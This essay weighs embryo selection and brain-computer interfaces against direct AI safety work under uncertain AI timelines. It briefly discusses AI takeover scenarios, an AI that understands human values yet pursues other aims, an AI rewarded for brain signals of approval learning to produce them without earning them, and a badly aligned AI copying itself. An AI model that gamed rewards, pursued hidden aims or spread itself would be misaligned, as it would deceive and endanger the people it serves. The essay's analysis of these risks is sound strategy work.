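Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, makes the case for it in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. He mainly argues that good outcomes need more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Similarly, he thinks people can build a dangerous AI by trial and error, because they can try again after each failure. They can't learn to make superintelligence safe this way if the first failure kills everyone. They would have to get it right by thinking, so extra intelligence should help safety more than AI development.

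He also thinks that raising human intelligence would make AI less tempting. If millions of brilliant scientists were already curing cancer and slowing ageing, there would be less reason to risk building a machine that might do it. AI developers can easily dismiss warnings from people who know less about AI, but they would find it harder to dismiss people who were obviously more capable than they are.

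Yudkowsky and Soares express a similar hope in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online material for their book. They think AI alignment is solvable but that today's researchers can't tell a real solution from one that only seems plausible. They compare these researchers to alchemists who sincerely believed they could make gold. People one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or John von Neumann might notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting bad ideas to work. Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest, in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, that such people might design better treaties and institutions even if they couldn't solve alignment.

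Current embryo selection can't produce such people in useful numbers. Suppose it raises average IQ by 5 points without changing the spread. Of 100,000 selected children, about 380 would have an IQ above 145, compared with 135 without selection. That is almost three times as many, but about 180,000 such children are already born worldwide each year, assuming IQ has the same unselected distribution everywhere. The argument therefore depends on the stronger methods, none of which is ready.

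Those methods may also take effect too late. Children need 20 to 25 years to become researchers, so a child conceived in 2027 would start work around 2050. Ord's median for AI that could take over the world is 2038. Even Kokotajlo's wide distribution from spring 2026 gave only about a 10% chance that AI would take more than 25 years to match top experts. This lead time removes most of the value of starting now, unless something delays AI.

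Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that enhancement is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032 and can't run alongside AI development, so they want a ban first. Supporters of enhancement add that a ban needs a plan for using the time, and that people will regret not starting enhancement work earlier if AI is further away than expected.

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but there is no obvious way to do it. Geneticists can learn which variants matter by studying people who are already alive, but a drug or gene therapy for adult brains would need years of experiments on volunteers. Adult brains are also less flexible than children's, and harder to reach than the DNA of a single cell.

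Another objection is that enhanced people might work on AI instead of preventing disasters. Benson-Tilsen calls this valid, but replies that if society steers its cleverest people into dangerous work, that is a deep problem that will also take intelligence to solve. He thinks more intelligent developers would realize sooner that AI could kill them, just as people who understand exponential growth worried sooner about a pandemic.

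The current leaders of AI companies are poor evidence for this. Many are very intelligent and say publicly that AI could be catastrophic, but they keep building it because they expect their rivals to build it anyway. More intelligence might help them negotiate an end to the race, but it doesn't remove the incentive to compete.

Benson-Tilsen's shortest argument is a reversal test. He asks whether making people less intelligent would reduce the risk from AI, and answers no. He says it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the best one, so making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk. But the test only works for people who already believe that intelligence helps more than it harms. Someone who thinks intelligent people are the source of the danger can answer yes, since a less intelligent species would not have built advanced AI.

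### Are enhanced humans safer than AI?

Chalmers expected that a superhuman mind that began as a human would keep basic human values, but Millidge thinks that enhanced humans would be harder to align than AI. People have selfish drives, some of them scheme, and power tends to corrupt them. Developers can edit an AI system, read much of its reasoning, go back to an earlier version, and test thousands of copies, but they can't do any of this with a person. They can also copy a well-behaved AI, whereas every enhanced child would be different. An experiment on how a set of genes affects character takes about 20 years.

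He also doubts that enhancement would be useful for long. If scientists understood the brain well enough to read and correct an enhanced person's thoughts, they could probably copy human minds into computers or build AI on the same principles. The one advantage he sees is that society would have decades to prepare, plus another 10 to 20 years of warning after the first group was born.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that slightly enhanced people would have the same kind of brain and the same emotions as everyone else. The two would start with visibly kind people, increase intelligence slowly and put the researchers in well-designed institutions. They admit that a power grab is a reasonable worry.

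A longer reply, *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, adds several reasons why enhanced people might treat others well. They would grow up in different families and countries, so no company would control them all, and they would need the same air, food and laws as everyone else. They would also be expensive to raise, so ordinary people would keep their jobs for longer. A commenter there argues that it would be fine if 1% of them were psychopaths because the other 99% could deal with them, whereas one badly aligned AI could make a million copies of itself.

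The commenter seems right to me that variety among humans is an advantage, though Millidge counts it as a disadvantage, because a mistake in one person doesn't spread to the rest. That protection would weaken if every clinic used the same score. Variants linked to higher intelligence also tend to go with lower conscientiousness and, more weakly, with lower agreeableness. If parents all selected for the same variants, they could slightly lower both traits across a generation without meaning to.

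The two sides also have different levels of enhancement in mind. Millidge imagines millions of people with IQs of perhaps 300, while Yudkowsky and Soares want many researchers only a little beyond Einstein. Smaller changes make it easier to believe that people's values will stay the same. But researchers only slightly better than today's best may not be able to solve a problem that nobody has solved yet. Supporters need a level of enhancement high enough to help but low enough to be safe, and nobody knows whether one exists.

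### Benefits and harms without a singularity

Preventing disease is the best reason for embryo selection if no singularity comes. The case is clearest for single-gene diseases such as cystic fibrosis, which clinics have long tested embryos for. Most common diseases depend on many genes, so the results are harder to interpret. In studies reviewed in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, discarding only the highest-risk embryos lowers the relative risk of a disease by less than 10%, but choosing the lowest-risk embryo can cut it by almost half with some current polygenic scores.

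Whether embryo selection is worth the cost depends on the family. In 2016, Branwen estimated that it would add $1,500 plus $200 per embryo to the cost of IVF, or $2,500 for five embryos. If selection halves a 1 in 100 risk of a serious disease, doctors have to test 200 families to prevent one case, at a cost of $500,000. If a family history raises the initial risk to 1 in 10, they have to test only 20 families, at a cost of $50,000. So selection against a serious disease could be a no-regret policy for high-risk couples who need IVF anyway, and a much weaker investment for everyone else.

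A halved risk can also mean only a small improvement in health. In the essay's simulation, selecting among ten embryos cuts cases of severe obesity, defined as a body mass index above 40, by about 45%, but lowers the average index by only about one point. Someone who goes from 41 to 40 no longer counts as a case but is hardly any healthier. For cancer, the reduction would be real, because a tumour either develops or doesn't. Schizophrenia may be more like obesity, in which case selection would mostly make symptoms a little milder.

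Selecting for one trait can also affect others. The simulation suggests that choosing the embryo with the highest predicted educational attainment out of ten would raise the risk of bipolar disorder by a factor of about 1.4. Herasight found that American children with higher intelligence scores had fewer symptoms of attention disorders and psychosis, and no more autistic symptoms. That is reassuring, but the children were only 9 or 10, and the study compared children from different families rather than siblings.

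Apart from any bearing on the Singularity, the value of selecting for intelligence is doubtful. In Herasight's data, people with higher polygenic scores than their siblings had slightly more education and income but were no happier. Using the 2016 score, Branwen estimated that selection would yield between a loss of $358 and a gain of $6,230 per couple, depending on the assumed value of an IQ point.

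These calculations leave out the effects on other people. Martschenko and Trejo warn in *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* that social inequality could become biological. A cycle of IVF costs tens of thousands of dollars in the United States, and Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, doesn't cover it. Today's gains of a few IQ points are far smaller than the advantage rich children get from good schools and inherited money. But if parents could buy 30 points, the gap between rich and poor children could become enormous, and rich families could widen it in each generation.

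A commenter on the reply to Millidge expects the technology to become cheap and to spread slowly enough for governments to widen access. Public funding would help, but closing the ancestry gap would still require researchers to collect data from a wider range of people.

Martschenko and Trejo also fear that people will see selected children as better than others, even if the scores predict very little. Parents might expect too much of a selected child, and other children might face discrimination. The history of eugenics makes these fears hard to dismiss. In the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people whom officials considered unfit, and the Supreme Court upheld the practice in 1927. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000. Many respected scientists supported such laws, on evidence much weaker than today's.

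Embryo selection differs in that parents choose for themselves and nobody loses the right to have children. But even without a law, parents who would rather not select may feel that they have no choice if most of their child's future classmates have had a 15-point IQ boost.

The argument from AI could make this worse, because a government that believed its survival depended on a generation of enhanced researchers would have a strong motive to pressure couples into taking part and to push their children towards one kind of work. A child selected to work on AI alignment might prefer a different career, and a programme that respected that choice would have to expect fewer researchers than the number of children it had funded.

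Martschenko and Trejo report that Britain, France and Germany ban polygenic embryo selection, with loopholes, while the United States has almost no rules. At least two American companies, Nucleus and Herasight, already sell predictions of intelligence. *Iterated embryo selection* cites surveys in which 13% to 28% of the public approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Approval of IVF was similarly low before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and rose sharply afterwards.

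American regulators could require companies to publish how they build their scores, show how well the scores work among siblings and in each ancestry group, and report expected gains per birth instead of per embryo. This would cost little and would protect parents whatever happens with AI. Funders also have a strong reason to support research on lab-made eggs, even if they accept none of the arguments about superintelligence, because it could let infertile and same-sex couples have children genetically related to both parents. If the research succeeds, it would also remove the main limit on selecting for intelligence, so rules on access and coercion should be in place before then.

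## Brain-computer interfaces

Brain implants appeal to people who want humans to keep pace with AI, partly because an implant can start working within weeks of surgery on an adult, whereas genetically selected children take two decades to grow up. But so far almost everyone who has benefited is paralysed, and the best devices restore part of what healthy people can do.

### How an interface works

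Neurons communicate through brief electrical pulses, and most interfaces detect these with electrodes. Fine electrodes inside the brain can detect pulses from single neurons. Electrodes on the brain's surface or in a nearby blood vessel pick up the combined activity of many neurons, so they provide less detail, but they do less damage to the brain.

Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, follow a man they call T15, who was 45 when he joined their trial in 2023. He has ALS, a disease that kills the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and can no longer speak clearly. His interface works like this:

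1. Surgeons placed four grids of 64 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls the muscles used in speech. Wires run from them to connectors on his skull.
2. When T15 tries to speak, a computer measures the voltage at each electrode 30,000 times a second and summarises the activity in steps of 20 milliseconds.
3. A neural network trained on his earlier attempts estimates which of 39 English speech sounds he is trying to make.
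4. Language models turn the sounds into the most likely words, from a vocabulary of 125,000.
5. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic voice modelled on his own from before the illness can read them out.

The decoder relies on attempted movements of the mouth and throat, not on thoughts in general. To move a cursor, T15 imagines moving his right hand. His neural signals drift over time, so the software keeps retraining itself on new sentences.

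Interfaces can also send signals into the brain by passing small currents through electrodes. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, cites devices that deliver stimulation in response to epileptic activity, and an experiment in which artificial touch helped a person control a robotic arm. Restoring sight has been much harder. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, report that after decades of work on electrodes in the retina, every patient with such an implant was still legally blind.

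### What patients can do

Over 19 months, T15 used his interface for more than 3,800 hours at home, mostly without researchers present. He produced almost two million words at an average of 56 words a minute and kept a full-time job. Before the implant, he could type 6.3 words a minute with a head-controlled mouse.

T15 rated 53% of the interface's sentences exactly right, 26% mostly right and about 8% wrong, and he corrected another 13%. The newest decoder got 99.2% of the words right when he repeated sentences from a screen, so ordinary conversation is clearly a harder test. He also used the cursor to select targets at 2.9 bits per second, which is roughly one correct choice every 2.6 seconds on a grid of 196 squares.

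Elon Musk's company Neuralink uses flexible threads and a wireless implant. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* collects the company's own figures, which show several participants reaching 8 to 10 bits a second with a cursor, the range it gives for healthy people using a mouse. Some typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining moving their ten fingers. The company had 21 participants in January 2026. By November it had more than 30 and had announced that American regulators had approved a pivotal trial, the kind used to seek permission to sell a device. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stresses that the implant is still experimental.

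Paradromics, another American company, put its first long-term implant in a patient in June 2026. By September she could choose her own words and talk to her grandchildren on the phone. The company's announcement quotes three error-free sentences, which are encouraging but are little evidence of her usual speed or accuracy.

Synchron avoids opening the skull by threading its device through a blood vessel. In a trial that Peter Mitchell and colleagues reported in 2023, none of four patients died or suffered lasting disability because of the device within a year. Such devices have generally given slower control than electrodes inside the brain. But surface electrodes can be reliable for simple tasks. In a trial described in *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces*, a person with ALS used six spoken commands for three months without recalibrating the system.

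Implants can last for years, but not always as long as the patient needs them. *Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* (Vansteensel, Leinders and colleagues, 2024) describes a person who used one at home for seven years. The implant became unreliable because the person's brain signals had weakened, although the device showed no sign of a fault. T15's signals stayed fairly stable for 19 months.

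All of this evidence comes from very few people. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication*, a 2025 review, found 15 studies of electrodes inside the brain, covering 29 cases. None of the patients had useful movement in their arms or legs, so the studies can't show what an implant would do for a healthy person.

Sam Altman's start-up, Merge Labs, wants to do without electrodes. It launched in January 2026 with $252 million, some of it from OpenAI. According to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, it will first try to detect neural activity with ultrasound, helped by proteins that strengthen the signal. Infobae's *Nueva startup de Sam Altman de tecnología cerebral con chips* (2026) says the ultrasound would detect changes in blood flow. Blood flow takes a few seconds to respond to neural activity, which is slow for decoding speech, so the approach depends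 heavily on the proteins, which the company would also have to get safely into people's neurons. It has no human results to compare with T15's.

### How fast is 56 words a minute?

A bit is the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. English is so predictable that each new character carries only about one bit. Zheng and Meister count five characters to a word, so a word is worth about 5 bits. T15's rate is therefore

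56/60 words a second × 5 bits a word ≈ 4.7 bits a second

This is slightly too high because it ignores his errors. The table uses the same 5 bits a word for everyone.

| Method | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| T15's head mouse | 6.3 | 0.5 |
| Neuralink's fastest reported typing | 40 | 3.3 |
| T15's speech interface | 56 | 4.7 |
| A very fast typist | 120 | 10 |
| Speech at a comfortable pace for listeners | 160 | 13 |

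T15 communicates at about a third of the speed of ordinary speech. That ratio is the same however many bits are assigned to a word, but the absolute rates in bits per second depend on that number. Zheng and Meister also list a study of 17 languages that uses a different method and puts speech at 39 bits a second.

The general estimate is that people act, perceive and think at about 10 bits a second. It counts only differences that matter to the task, so pressing a key slightly harder adds nothing. The estimate is rough, because the examples range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to as much as 50 for recognising objects. But even 50 is tiny compared with the 100 million bits a second the optic nerve can carry.

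Recording from more neurons doesn't by itself raise this figure. T15's 256 electrodes produce 7.7 million measurements a second, from which the computer extracts fewer than five useful bits. Jiang thinks more electrodes would still make decoding more accurate and reliable, and control of a robotic arm smoother. Better decoding could bring T15 closer to the speed of ordinary speech, but to go far beyond it he would also have to think of things to say much faster.

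### Can people keep up by merging with AI?

Musk said in 2018 that Neuralink's long-term purpose was to make people "symbiotic with AI", because communicating through fingers is too slow. Altman had argued a year earlier that a merger of humans and machines had already begun through phones and social media. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) presents brain-computer interfaces as a natural way for anyone to interact with AI.

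Merging with AI can keep people competitive only if their minds produce useful content much faster than their bodies can express it, and the AI needs that content.

Zheng and Meister call the belief in a fast inner mind "the Musk illusion". People could have any of a thousand thoughts in the next second, so they feel as though they could have them all at once. Blindfolded Rubik's cube solving provides good evidence against this belief. In a record 12.78-second solve, the solver spent about 5.5 seconds studying the cube and the rest turning it. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so the solver took in 65 bits at about 12 bits a second. If slow hands were the main limit, studying the cube should have taken far less time than turning it. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits a second, a rate a telephone can already handle.

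Jiang is a little more open to the idea. All these measurements come from people using their ordinary bodies for fixed tasks, and he accepts that an interface might reveal a faster stream of plans or meanings. He still expects the gains to shrink as interfaces improve, because people have to form an intention and recognise it as their own before it counts as something they meant to say.

Suppose an implant raised a person's output from 10 to 40 bits a second, and this made the person four times as capable. If AI capability doubled every year, the implant would make up for two years of AI progress. After that, the person would fall behind again, while developers could keep adding faster computers and more copies of the AI.

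A very capable AI also probably would not need so much from a person. In the mid-2000s, teams of humans and chess programs could beat programs playing alone, but today's best programs gain little from human help. Perhaps the human would only set the goals. That might be valuable, but people can state a goal in a few sentences, so a keyboard would do. If the AI instead needed constant, detailed guidance, the person would be the slowest part of the system even with an excellent interface.

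Software can make an interface seem faster by guessing what the user means. T15's language models already do some of this, and Infobae reports that OpenAI sees the challenge as reconstructing a person's intention without inventing it. If an AI writes a page after detecting a two-word intention, the output is fast, but the AI has done most of the thinking.

Merge Labs' technology may also arrive too late. Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026) quotes the company as thinking "in decades rather than years", whereas Ord's median forecast for AI that could take over the world is 2038.

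### Could interfaces help people solve safety problems?

If an interface made researchers clever enough to control AI, people might not need to match it. The interface would have to improve reasoning or learning in healthy people before the dangerous systems arrive.

Bostrom gave the standard objection in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that healthy people can get most of an implant's benefits, such as searching the internet or running a calculation, from an ordinary computer without risking infection or bleeding in the brain. Their eyes already supply far more information than they can make sense of, so a faster connection wouldn't help unless the brain could process the extra data. Nobody can simply copy knowledge into a brain like a file, because each brain stores what it knows in its own way.

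The trial results support him so far. If Neuralink's figures are right, its best participants can use a cursor about as well as a healthy person with a mouse. That is remarkable for someone who can't move their hands, but it gives a healthy person no reason to have brain surgery. External sensors do much worse. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people managed about 5 to 6 bits a second with a mouse and less than half a bit with Brainfingers, a commercial device worn on the head. This suggests that a cheap headset won't replace the mouse soon, though it is little evidence of how implants will develop.

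Typing speed rarely limits safety researchers. A researcher who writes 1,000 words a day at 40 words a minute spends 25 minutes typing. A brain-computer interface that made typing instant would save those 25 minutes but would not make the difficult part of the work easier.

Skills would be hard to upload too. Jiang points out that a pianist's brain activity fits that pianist's hands, muscles and years of practice, so stimulating the same pattern in someone else wouldn't make them a pianist. Well-timed stimulation might help them learn faster, though. Jiang leaves open whether an interface could ever write facts or abstract ideas into the brain, which would matter more for AI safety than uploading motor skills.

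Bostrom's objection is weaker against a device that changes how well the brain works. Robert Hampson and colleagues reported in 2018 that stimulating the hippocampus, a region important for memory, improved memory test scores by roughly a third in a small group of people with epilepsy. Similar devices might eventually help healthy people, but remembering more pictures in a test is very different from finding a new idea in AI safety. Supporters of interfaces as a way to raise human intelligence should want experiments that measure reasoning and learning, since moving a cursor faster is poor evidence of either.

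### Could brain data help to align AI?

People don't always say what they want, and sometimes they don't know. Brain recordings might show AI developers more about human values than words and choices do. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Patrick Mineault and colleagues, 2024) collects several versions of this idea, including training AI on brain data and inferring the brain's goals from the data.

This argument holds only if the brain contains useful information about values that people can't express in other ways, and if AI systems go wrong because they lack it.

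The first assumption could be true, but a brain signal can differ from a considered preference. Jiang notes that a word may be active in the brain as one of several candidates, and that a person may prepare an action and then decide against it. Someone on a diet might respond strongly to cake but still want an assistant that doesn't order any. An AI trained on that response would learn about an impulse the person rejects. To find out which signals reflect real values, researchers would have to ask people, so they would still face the problem they hoped to avoid.

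Current implants also record from the wrong places. T15's electrodes are in an area that controls movement because his attempted speech is easiest to decode there. Nobody has a large set of recordings from healthy people making difficult moral choices.

The second assumption is harder to defend. Language models can already describe human values in detail, and many safety researchers worry less that an AI will misunderstand those values than that it will understand them and pursue something else. Better data about what people want wouldn't reveal an AI's hidden aim. Using that data in training could even create a new problem, because an AI rewarded for producing signs of approval in the brain might learn to produce them without doing anything that deserves approval.

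Brain-computer interfaces may also have smaller uses. Some brain signals appear when a person notices a mistake, so an interface could use them to alert a robot to its error before the person says anything. This would help someone who can't speak or press a button, though for most other people a button would be cheaper.

### What interfaces are worth without a singularity

The case for brain-computer interfaces is very good for people who have lost their speech. T15 now communicates about nine times as fast as he did with his head mouse, and he prefers the implant to his earlier alternatives.

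Zheng and Meister doubt that most other patients need a brain-computer interface. The great majority of paralysed people can hear and speak, so they can dictate to a computer and steer a machine with a few spoken commands. A device that films a room and describes it aloud may help a blind person more than a retinal implant would.

Eye tracking is also a serious alternative to implants. On a grid of small squares, T15 was much faster with his neural cursor, at 2.9 bits a second compared with 0.8 for eye tracking. With larger squares, he was faster with eye tracking, at 2.6 bits a second compared with 1.7, and he still uses it for most buttons on the interface. However, some patients eventually lose control of their eyes. The person in Vansteensel and colleagues' study used the implant more as eye tracking became difficult. Trials should therefore compare an implant with the best alternative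 that each patient can still use.

The most obvious drawback is surgery. Neuralink said in January 2026 that its device had caused no serious harm. With 21 participants, though, seeing no cases is consistent with a true rate of up to about 13% per person. A patient who can barely communicate might reasonably accept that risk, but it would be far too high for a healthy office worker. Implants can also fail without injuring anyone. Some threads pulled back from the brain of Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, the subject of Vance's *The Merge*, and the company had to change its methods.

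A patient may depend on the manufacturer for decades. Zheng and Meister report that the major companies behind retinal implants went out of business and left patients with abandoned hardware in their eyes. Someone who speaks through an implant could likewise lose the ability to speak if its manufacturer failed. Before a device goes on sale, regulators could require its maker to set aside money for repairs and removal, and to give another company what it would need to keep the software running. The 15 studies in the review also depended on a single company, Blackrock Neurotech, for all their electrodes.

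Privacy is also a problem, because a good decoder may pick up more than the user wants to share. Paradromics says it can distinguish patterns for attempted speech from those for speech that its patient only imagines. Erin Kunz and colleagues, who decoded some imagined speech in 2025, tested a safeguard in which the device ignores imagined speech until the user thinks of a password. T15 can turn on a "privacy mode" that stops recording. Otherwise, the system saves his data and uses it to train future decoders, which improves his decoded speech but also creates a very personal archive.

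Chile added protection for brain activity to its constitution in 2021, and Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024. Such laws can limit who sells or shares the recordings, but they don't fully protect a patient who has to accept a company's terms to speak. The device should therefore also let users process their data locally and delete it. It seems good for all speech interfaces to follow Jiang's rule that a decoded thought becomes communication only when the user has selected and confirmed it.

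Confirmation also helps against manipulation. A language model that completes sentences could steer a user towards certain words, and a tired patient might accept them. Stimulation could affect people more directly. Deep-brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease already makes some patients more impulsive as a side effect, and a company or government with bad intentions might seek such effects deliberately.

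A speech implant for a few thousand patients probably passes the no-regret test, because it would do about as much good in a singularity as without one, and no great harm. A cheap two-way interface in a billion healthy people could give a hostile AI direct access to their brains, so it might well do more harm than good in a singularity. Funders can support medical devices without supporting mass use in healthy people. They can pay for better speech decoding, safer surgery and long-term care, and require strong evidence of benefit before anyone implants stimulating electrodes in healthy people.

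## Comparing the three kinds of work when the date is unknown

Software repairs, embryo tests for serious disease and implants for people who can't speak can all be worthwhile even if no singularity comes. To serve as preparation for one, each would have to be ready before it arrives, and nobody knows when that would be.

### Discounting for lead time

If transformative AI arrives before a project has any effect, the project can't influence how the arrival goes. The value of a project as preparation is therefore roughly

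value if it is ready in time × chance that transformative AI has not arrived by then

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord applies this to writing a book. He allows about five years to plan it, find a publisher, write it, have it published and influence readers. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of its value. He used to think it was too late to write another book, but now thinks he gave that worry too much weight.

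Genetic enhancement takes much longer, because a child conceived today needs 20 to 25 years to become a researcher. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo gave about a 10% chance that AI would take more than 25 years to match top experts, so a 25-year project keeps about 10% of its value. Ord's median is 12 years away, and he gives a 10% chance of more than 100 years, so on his forecast the project keeps between 10% and 50% of its value. A smooth curve through his figures gives about a third.

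| Lead time | Example | Value kept, Ord | Value kept, Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | an emergency plan | over 90% | about 90% |
| 5 years | a book | 80% | a little under 50% |
| 25 years | children selected as embryos today | about a third | about 10% |
| 40 years | children from a method that needs another 15 years of development | about a quarter | under 10% |

Kokotajlo has since moved his forecasts earlier, so the last column is probably too generous by his current estimates. The last row matters most for genetic enhancement, because today's embryo selection adds only a few IQ points and the stronger methods don't yet work in humans.

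The lead time for brain-computer interfaces depends on their purpose. A speech implant can help a paralysed patient within weeks of surgery. No existing implant makes healthy people better at reasoning, and Merge Labs talks about its own technology in terms of decades. Working on adults avoids the 20-year wait for children to grow up, but only once a working device exists.

A long lead time doesn't rule a project out. On Ord's forecast, a three-year project keeps 90% of its value, so a 25-year project is better if it would achieve more than about 2.7 times as much for the same money. On Kokotajlo's forecast, the 25-year project has to achieve nine times as much as a one-year project. Ord points out that people's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that if someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to pay off, it will still be their best about half the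 time after they allow for AI timelines. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) reports a more cautious version, in which a five-year project might lose as much as 50% of its value, though that loss hardly matters if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good.

The formula also treats unfinished projects as worthless, which undervalues some research. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could hand half-finished alignment research to AI systems that can do research, once these exist, so that the systems would rely less on their own judgement about what to study. This works only if the systems are capable and honest enough to continue the research. Genetic data might be useful to them in the same way, but a child selected for intelligence who is only eight when takeoff happens would be too young to help.

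### What can change the ranking

**One more person may do more good in a smaller field.** Suppose that the good a field does grows with the logarithm of the number of people in it, and that 2,000 people work on AI safety and 50 on human intelligence amplification. If the two fields would do equal good at the same size, one more person does 40 times as much good in the second. Dividing by 2.7 for the longer lead time leaves a factor of about 15. These numbers are invented, and people disagree about whether the fields would do equal good at the same size. A field can also be small because newcomers can't do much in it. Interfaces are less clearly neglected, since Neuralink and Merge Labs already have plenty of investors.

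Ord argues that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be in ten years, so direct work on it does more good now. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the chance that a project will finish too late.

**Whether the benefits compound.** Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, thought that technical research done decades ahead could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, because people see distant problems poorly and may work on the wrong one. But he thought an hour spent building a movement might lead to a hundred hours of later work. He had some experience of building one, having launched Giving What We Can with MacAskill in 2009. Its members promise to give away part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have now joined.

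When Ord gave that advice, the median expert in one survey expected roughly human-level AI in 2040. Ord's own median estimate for transformative AI is now 2038. The forecast date has hardly changed but 12 years have passed, so his argument supports more direct research today than it did then.

Saving resources to spend later can be better than spending them now, even with a large chance that AI arrives first, because the resources can grow in the meantime. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, at 10% to 25% a year. At 15%, resources grow 5.4-fold in 12 years. Ord's forecast gives a 50% chance that AI arrives before then, so the expected value of waiting is 2.7 times that of spending everything now. But that growth may not last, and the best opportunities may be gone by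 the time the money is ready.

Some work also has to happen in a fixed order. Ord's example is a skyscraper, where builders have to finish one floor before starting the next. Raising a generation of researchers is an extreme case, since no amount of money makes children grow up sooner. If anyone is going to do such work, this is a reason to begin early.

If AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, the companies responsible will probably be today's leaders, and many safety researchers work at them or know people who do. By 2045 the leaders may be other companies, a government project or a Chinese developer, and people who have influence now may have none. Forethought therefore separates the probability of a scenario from what it calls leverage, the good someone could do if it happened.

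For work to prevent a takeover by AI, leverage is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. Two researchers at Forethought estimated the value of that future for 2027, 2035 and 2045. They put it 30% to 50% higher for 2035 than for 2027, mainly because a sudden takeoff makes it easier for a handful of people to seize control. By their estimates, cutting the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in 2035 is worth as much as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027. They put the value lower for 2045 than for 2035 because they think an authoritarian government is then more likely to lead.

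The estimates are rough. One of the researchers calls several of the inputs "illegible guesses", and both say a different date could have come out best if they had made the estimates on another day. However, they are surely right that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the world is likely to go well afterwards, and people who compare timelines often leave this out.

### The three kinds of work in four futures

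In the table, "early and fast" means a takeoff of months or less that begins within about five years. "Late and fast" means an equally short takeoff that begins 25 or more years from now. In the "gradual" future, AI transforms the world over several decades. Entries marked E rest mainly on evidence, and those marked J mainly on judgement.

| Work | Early and fast | Late and fast | Gradual | No singularity |
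|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and preparation | Large benefit from measures ready within a year or two (J); little from slow-growing institutions (J) | Large benefit from institutions (J); today's technical methods may be obsolete (J) | Fairly large benefit, since officials can correct mistakes (J) | Good value for disease surveillance and software repairs (E); little from pure hedges (J) |
| Genetic enhancement | Almost no benefit, because the children are too young (E) | Possibly large benefit if stronger methods work (J) | Some benefit in the later decades (J) | Good value for couples at high risk of passing on a serious disease (E); doubtful value for intelligence (E) |
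| Brain-computer interfaces | Almost no benefit beyond today's patients (E) | Small benefit unless implants improve reasoning (J); possible harm from mass use (J) | Growing medical benefit (J); little help in keeping up with AI (J) | Large benefit for a small number of patients (E) |

Almost all the evidence is about ordinary benefits or about what can't be ready in time. Nobody has measured how much any of this work would help in an intelligence explosion, so the large benefits in the table are matters of judgement. The claim that genetic enhancement can't help within five years is among the most secure, because it depends only on how long children take to grow up.

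The table leaves out a fast takeoff in 10 to 15 years, which is close to Ord's median. In that case genetic enhancement would do as little as in the early future, because the oldest children would still be at school. Safety work would do about as well as in the late future, because there would have been time to build institutions and train people.

Safety and preparation is the only row with a plausible large benefit in both fast futures, so it is the best choice for someone who must pick one kind of work without knowing the date. But not every project of this kind has that advantage. An agency that takes ten years to build won't help if takeoff begins in two, and a poor safety project can do less good than a well-run trial of a speech implant.

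The value of genetic enhancement depends much more on AI arriving late. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen (writing as TsviBT, 2023) wants people to prepare for AI that arrives in 20 or 50 years as well as in the next 10. That is reasonable, but if AI takes 25 years to arrive, ordinary researchers will have had 25 years to make it safe. Enhanced researchers would matter most if that work had failed, but slightly better researchers might also fail to solve a problem that a generation of good ones could not.

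### Do the three compete or support each other?

A pause in AI development is the clearest way one kind of work could help another, because genetic enhancement will probably come too late without one. The delay would have to be very long. Plan A would put off superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, when a child conceived at the start would be about nine. Bostrom's calculations for people alive today suggested waiting roughly 7 to 17 years, which is also too short. If superintelligence could end all deaths at once, a 25-year delay would lead to about 1.55 billion deaths at the present rate. Someone who counts only people alive today should accept that delay only if it cuts the chance of everyone dying by at least 19 percentage points. A ten-year pause might still be enough if superintelligence was going to take 15 years anyway.

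*How do AI timelines affect existential risk* notes that cognitive enhancement could make AI safer, but that delaying superintelligence leaves people exposed for longer to other threats, such as engineered diseases. Disease surveillance and other defences would make a long delay safer, which is another way preparation supports genetic work.

One reader of Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area* suggests making AI safe first and then using it to develop human enhancement quickly. If that is possible, most of the benefit of enhancement will come anyway, and money spent on it now only brings the benefit forward. But this doesn't answer those who think people need to be smarter before they can make AI safe.

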